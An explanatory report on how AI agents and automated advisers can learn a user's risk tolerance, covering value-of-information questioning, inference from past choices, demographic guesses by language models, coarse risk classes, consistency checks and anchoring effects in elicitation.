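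Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest using choices from the agent's own area of work. Their example for a travel agent compares two journeys:

- **Long layover:** a 40% chance of 14 hours and a 60% chance of 16 hours.
- **Short layover:** a 40% chance of 8 hours and a 60% chance of 20 hours.

Both journeys take 15.2 hours on average, so a user who cares only about travel time and picks the first is being cautious. The agent could then improve the second journey until the user switches. Instead of asking a series of questions, the agent can have users mark on a slider the point where they would switch.

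Wang and Wong (2026), in *PreFER*, propose showing clients one investment at a time instead. The client sees its possible gains and losses, scores how well it fits, and says whether it is too cautious or too bold. The automated adviser then updates its estimate of the client's risk aversion and proposes another investment, until the score is high enough. The method's practical advantage is that clients judge a proposal before they know how it turns out. In Wang and Wong's model, one error-free score is enough to identify the client's risk aversion if the client also says whether the investment is too cautious or too bold. When scores contain errors, the chance of an acceptable proposal approaches 100% as the client scores more proposals. These are mathematical results for an idealized client, and Wang and Wong did not test the method on people.

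### When a question is worth asking

Waiting instead of buying at $400 costs the logarithmic user the equivalent of $8, while buying instead of waiting costs the risk-neutral user $10. If the two types are equally likely and the agent can't ask, the expected loss is 0.5 × $8 = $4 if it waits and 0.5 × $10 = $5 if it buys. The agent should therefore wait, and knowing the user's type for certain would be worth $4.

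An answer that is wrong 20% of the time is worth less. The table shows the expected loss for each number of answers, assuming the agent then makes the best choice.

| Answers | Expected loss | Gain from the last answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4.00 | |
| 1 | $1.80 | $2.20 |
| 2 | $1.64 | $0.16 |
| 3 | $0.94 | $0.70 |

The second answer helps by showing whether a third question is needed, which is the case 32% of the time. On its own, it seems almost worthless, because it either confirms the first answer or returns the agent to even odds. If each question takes 50 cents' worth of the user's effort, an agent that looks only one question ahead stops after the first. An agent that plans to ask a second question, and a third only if the first two answers disagree, uses another 66 cents' worth of effort on average and gains 86 cents.

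A single question easily passes this test if only the user's time counts. Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues (2019), in *Robo-advising*, value an investor's time at $29.51 an hour, based on the median US household income. At that rate, a question that takes 30 seconds costs about 25 cents. But interruptions also break people's concentration. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) counts every question an agent asks and adds a penalty for those that are hard to read or unlikely to produce a useful answer.

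The value of asking also depends on the fare. Below $390 both users would buy, and above $408 both would wait, so the answer can't change what the agent does. Perfect knowledge of the user's risk tolerance is worth most at $399, where it saves $4.50. It is worth nothing if the airline offers the refundable $460 ticket, because both users prefer that ticket. Asking is worth more when the stakes are higher. If the agent can reuse the answer for ten similar trips, each with its own $1,000 budget, one question is worth about $22.

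Some systems instead choose the question that most reduces their uncertainty about the user. At a fare of $420, such a system might still ask whether the user is cautious, even though it would wait whatever the answer was.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites research showing that the timing of an interruption affects the results of a task. The time limit is stricter with air fares, because if the agent asks after the price has risen from $400 to $600, the user can no longer buy the ticket for $400.

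### Language models that choose their own questions

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the same reasoning to language models:

1. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability.
2. For each question it could ask, it predicts the possible answers and how each would change those probabilities.
3. It calculates how much the answer would improve its final choice on average, and subtracts the cost of asking.
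4. It asks the best question if the result is positive, and otherwise acts.

The formula for the value of a question q is

VoI(q) = Σ p(y) × V(b after answer y) − V(b)

where p(y) is the chance of answer y, b is the set of probabilities, and V is the expected value of the best available action. For the first question about the flight, this is −$1.80 − (−$4.00) = $2.20.

The researchers tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, online shopping and flight choice. In the flight task, the model saw which flights a user had picked in five earlier rounds and could ask questions before predicting the user's favourite among three new ones. Across all tasks, the method matched or beat the best alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned those alternatives to each condition.

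In a combined test of animal guessing and diagnosis, the method scored −0.96 with Gemini when the penalty for asking questions was highest, while an agent that never asked scored 0. With accurate probabilities, a method that asks only when the expected benefit exceeds the penalty should do at least as well on average as never asking, so Gemini must have overestimated how much its questions would help. Dong and colleagues also found that the models' probabilities were less accurate for diagnoses than for animals. Nobody has checked how accurate such probabilities are for a user's risk tolerance.

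In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) add the option of acting and letting the user correct the result. They tested their method, REVOIR, on simulated cooking tasks in which users had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the unstated preferences. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50%.

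In a separate test on ambiguous questions, REVOIR asked fewer questions when users could correct its answers. That makes sense for a dinner plan or a draft email, but a correction comes too late once an agent has bought a nonrefundable ticket. In the same test, ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions when they were given more time to reason, so a company shouldn't assume that a model that reasons longer will check with its user more often.

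REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it could stop asking too early in the way the table showed. Its test users were simulated and knew their own preferences, while a real person may not have a firm view about gambling on fares.

Training can teach a model to ask better questions, but the skill may not carry over to other tasks. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trained models to copy a program that calculates the most informative question. When the researchers left one task out of the training, the improvement did not extend to it. A model trained to ask good questions about shopping may need separate training for questions about risk.

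### Learning from past behaviour

An agent with access to a user's bookings or trades can learn the user's risk tolerance without asking. It can copy the user's past choices, or it can use inverse reinforcement learning to estimate what the user was trying to achieve and apply that to new situations. Clatterbuck and colleagues see an advantage in using real choices of the kind the agent will make, since these don't depend on memory. But a record often leaves out the options the user rejected, and an agent may assume that the user compared options they never saw.

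A user's choices are harder to interpret when the agent doesn't know the user's beliefs. Suppose a user buys at $400 instead of waiting, and the agent doesn't know how likely the user thought a price drop was. If the user's estimate is equally likely to be anything from 50% to 90%, a risk-neutral user buys about 42% of the time and a cautious user with logarithmic utility about 56%. One purchase then raises the chance that the user is cautious from 50% to only 57%, compared with 80% for one direct answer. Measured by the average change in the logarithm of the odds, it takes about 20 such decisions to buy or wait to equal one answer.

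Alsabah and colleagues combine observation with asking. Their automated adviser works in monthly steps and uses a different level of risk aversion, θ, for calm, medium and volatile markets:

1. In each of the first five months of a given type of market, it asks the investor to choose how much to put in stocks.
2. It works out which θ would make that choice the best one, and averages the results.
3. After five choices, it invests alone in that type of market, using the average.

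The researchers assume that investors value a portfolio at its average return minus θ times its variance. The best share in stocks is then

w = (μ − r) / (2θσ²)

where μ is the average return on stocks, r is the safe return and σ is the standard deviation of stock returns. In the medium market, these are 0.875%, 0.2% and 4% a month. An investor who chooses 50% in stocks therefore has a θ of about 4.2, and one who chooses 70% has a θ of about 3.0.

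In simulations, investors often made large mistakes, but within two years the adviser did almost as well as one that knew their true θ. The paper's general formula would require nearly 25,000 choices to identify θ to the nearest 0.1 with 95% certainty, but five were enough for the adviser because a small error in θ hardly affects how well a portfolio suits the investor.

The simulation makes two assumptions that help the adviser. The first is that investors' mistakes cancel out on average. A person who always sounds bolder than they are would mislead the adviser permanently. The second is that investors share the adviser's forecasts. If the investor who chose 50% expected only half as much extra return from stocks, their θ would be 2.1, but the adviser would still estimate 4.2 because it would mistake their pessimism about returns for caution.

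Learning from behaviour also intrudes on the user's privacy. The records an agent needs can reveal debts, illnesses or a planned change of job that the user didn't mean to disclose. Dong and colleagues recommend collecting as little data as possible and letting users decline questions. If one question provides as much evidence as 20 bookings, asking is usually better for privacy. An agent could also keep its estimate and delete the records behind it, but the user would then find it harder to challenge a mistake.

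### Guessing from demographics

A new user has no history, so a developer might start from what is typical for the user's age, gender or income. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, tested this approach with the lottery choices of 1,307 people in four cities. The researchers gave GPT-4o and o1-mini each person's age, gender, education, income and city, and asked the models to choose as that person would. The table shows the average γ that fits each set of choices, where 0 is risk-neutral and 1 is logarithmic utility.

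| City | Real people | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.42 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| Hong Kong | 0.77 | 1.62 | 0.51 |
| Dhaka | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Nanjing | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

The errors are large. One gamble in the Sydney study offered an even chance of 20 or 0.5. Its certainty equivalent is about 7.3 at the participants' average risk aversion, but about 1.7 at GPT-4o's estimate. An agent that relied on this estimate would turn down many gambles its users would accept. The paper concludes that both models overestimate caution, but o1-mini underestimated it in Hong Kong. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

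Prompts in Chinese did not help. For Nanjing, GPT-4o's estimate rose from 0.36 to 0.95, even further from the real 0.13. A travel company that translated its agent's instructions could therefore unintentionally change how much risk the agent takes.

Models can also exaggerate a modest difference between groups when they judge individuals. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) asked two small open models to label 400 fictional people, half of them women. Llama 3 8B called 94.5% of the women risk-averse, but only 24.5% of the men. The researchers treat this as a success because earlier studies found that women are more cautious on average. But even if the averages differed by half a standard deviation, about 60% of women and 40% of men would fall in the more cautious half of the population.

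The same model was much less extreme when it had to act. It invested $6.33 out of $10 in stocks on behalf of men and $5.11 on behalf of women. In more complicated gambles, its choices did not differ significantly by gender. Liu and colleagues then used labels from the first test to train models to match each person's supposed attitude to risk. Checking a trained model against those labels could not reveal that the labels were wrong.

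Reusens and colleagues note that models given a description of a person may act stereotypically and have particular trouble following uncommon preferences. A cautious young man or a bold older woman would therefore be especially likely to get an agent with the wrong risk tolerance. A better model would only partly solve this, because facts such as age and income left most of the variation in people's answers unexplained in the American survey.

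### Starting with a few broad classes

Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that an agent can learn a precise risk level from the usual methods, so they recommend starting with a rough one. Users rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, and the agent puts them in one of five classes. The developer then decides what each class means for a particular task, such as getting to the airport for an international flight:

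| Answer | Class | Arrival before the flight |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Extreme risk aversion | 6 hours |
| 2–3 | Additional risk aversion | 4 hours |
| 4–6 | Average, the default | 3 hours |
| 7–8 | Additional risk love | 2 hours |
| 9–10 | Extreme risk love | 1 hour |

The agent can later adjust its risk tolerance for one kind of task without changing it for others. After a few trips, for example, it might ask whether the layovers were too long, too short or about right, and use the answer when booking flights but not when investing.

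Some evidence supports this combination of a general start and separate adjustments. In a survey of 22,000 Germans that Clatterbuck and colleagues cite, people's willingness to take risks in one area of life correlated at about 0.5 with their willingness in another. If the answers are equally spread out in both areas, someone two points above average with money would typically be about one point above average with health. A general answer is therefore a reasonable first guess, but it needs adjusting for each area.

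Clatterbuck and colleagues did not test the classes with users. The developer still chooses how many hours each class gets. A person who answers 7 one day and 6 the next would spend an extra hour at the airport, and larger changes in people's answers were common in the Basel–Berlin study.

The agent also needs to decide how quickly to revise its first classification of the user. Suppose the user's general answer makes the agent 80% sure that the user is cautious about fares. If the user then gives two answers about flights that point the other way, and each such answer is right 80% of the time, the agent's confidence falls to 50% and then to 20%. If the agent only observed bookings, it would have to see the user wait for a lower fare about ten times in a row to reach 20%.

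### Checking what the agent has learned

Each of the following checks catches some errors and misses others:

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a question | Careless answers | A misunderstanding that happens both times |
| Reversing a question | A habit of agreeing, or of choosing the first option | The same misunderstanding of the odds |
| Testing for consistent choices | Random or confused answers | A user who is consistently mistaken |
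| Showing simulated outcomes before the user confirms | A setting that doesn't do what the user expected | Errors in the agent's forecasts |
| Comparing later corrections with the recorded preference | A wrong record, or an attitude that differs for this task | Gambles the user never notices |
| Asking again after a change in circumstances | An outdated record | Gradual changes, and moods that will soon pass |

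A reversed pair could be "I would pay more today to avoid a price rise" and "I would risk a price rise for the chance of a cheaper ticket". Someone who agrees with both has probably not thought about the choice, or has no firm view.

To test for consistency, an agent can ask about several prices in random order. A user who would buy at $405 but wait at $395 has made a mistake, because buying is more attractive at the lower price. The test needs more than a few questions, because a user answering at random would look consistent half the time with three prices, but only about 11% of the time (7 of 64 answer patterns) with six. Even so, a user who thought that the 70% chance referred to a price rise could answer every question consistently and still mislead the agent about their risk tolerance.

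A preview can catch that misunderstanding. Before the user confirms a setting, the agent could explain that out of ten similar trips, it would expect to pay $300 for seven and $600 for three. Showing only one simulated trip would be misleading, because 70% of users would see only the $300 price. Even a good preview depends on the forecast. If the chance of a price rise is actually 50%, a user who approved a 30% chance hasn't agreed to that risk.

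Corrections are useful because they concern real decisions, but users correct some results more often than others. Suppose a cautious user complains about 80% of the $600 tickets and a risk-neutral user about 40%. One complaint raises the chance that the user is cautious from 50% to 67%, which is weaker evidence than a direct answer. A user who gets the $300 ticket has no reason to complain, even if they would have refused the gamble. Asking for a score before the price changes, as Wang and Wong propose, reduces this bias.

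Asking users about their risk tolerance again is most clearly justified after an event that affects their risk capacity, such as losing a job or buying a house. An adviser that rarely asks relies on old information, but asking too often can make the record worse by capturing passing moods. *Personalized Robo-Advising* (Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou, 2019) models clients who report more caution after the market falls and less after it rises.

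A simplified version shows how the two errors balance. Suppose a client's real attitude drifts by about 2 points a month on a scale from 0 to 100. Market moods distort an answer by about 6 points if the adviser asks monthly and by 6/√T points if it asks every T months, because rises and falls partly cancel out. The average squared error is then

36/T + 2T

which is smallest when T is about 4 months. If moods had twice the effect, the best interval would be about 8.5 months. Capponi and colleagues note that the automated adviser Wealthfront limited clients to one change of risk score a month and encouraged those who tried to change it more than three times in a year to find another manager.

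When a user's answer changes, the agent should ask why before it acts. In the test by Bakshi and colleagues, asking why kept the real changes and removed nearly all the mistaken ones.

### When the question shapes the answer

These checks can fail if the agent's own wording influences the user. A slider that starts at $430 may pull answers upward, just as default funds influenced employees who had actively changed their pension settings. A company can measure this by giving customers different starting points at random. If customers who start at $390 answer $402 on average, and those who start at $430 answer $414, a $40 difference in the starting point has moved the answers by $12, or 30%. The average without any pull would be

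(402 − 0.3 × 390) / 0.7 ≈ $407

This corrects the average answer but not individual answers, because some people ignore the starting point and others accept it without thinking. Leaving the field empty is simpler, though the order and range of prices in a list can also influence people.

Follow-up questions can have a similar effect. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that an agent might mention the user's taste for lower risk and then ask whether they want a longer layover to make a delay less likely. This reminds users of what the agent believes and invites them to agree. If that belief is wrong, their agreement makes the agent more confident in the mistake. It would be better to describe both flights without mentioning the earlier answer, and to vary which flight comes first. The agent should also store the question's exact wording and any preselected answer with the reply, so that someone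 who later reviews the record can see what the user was responding to.
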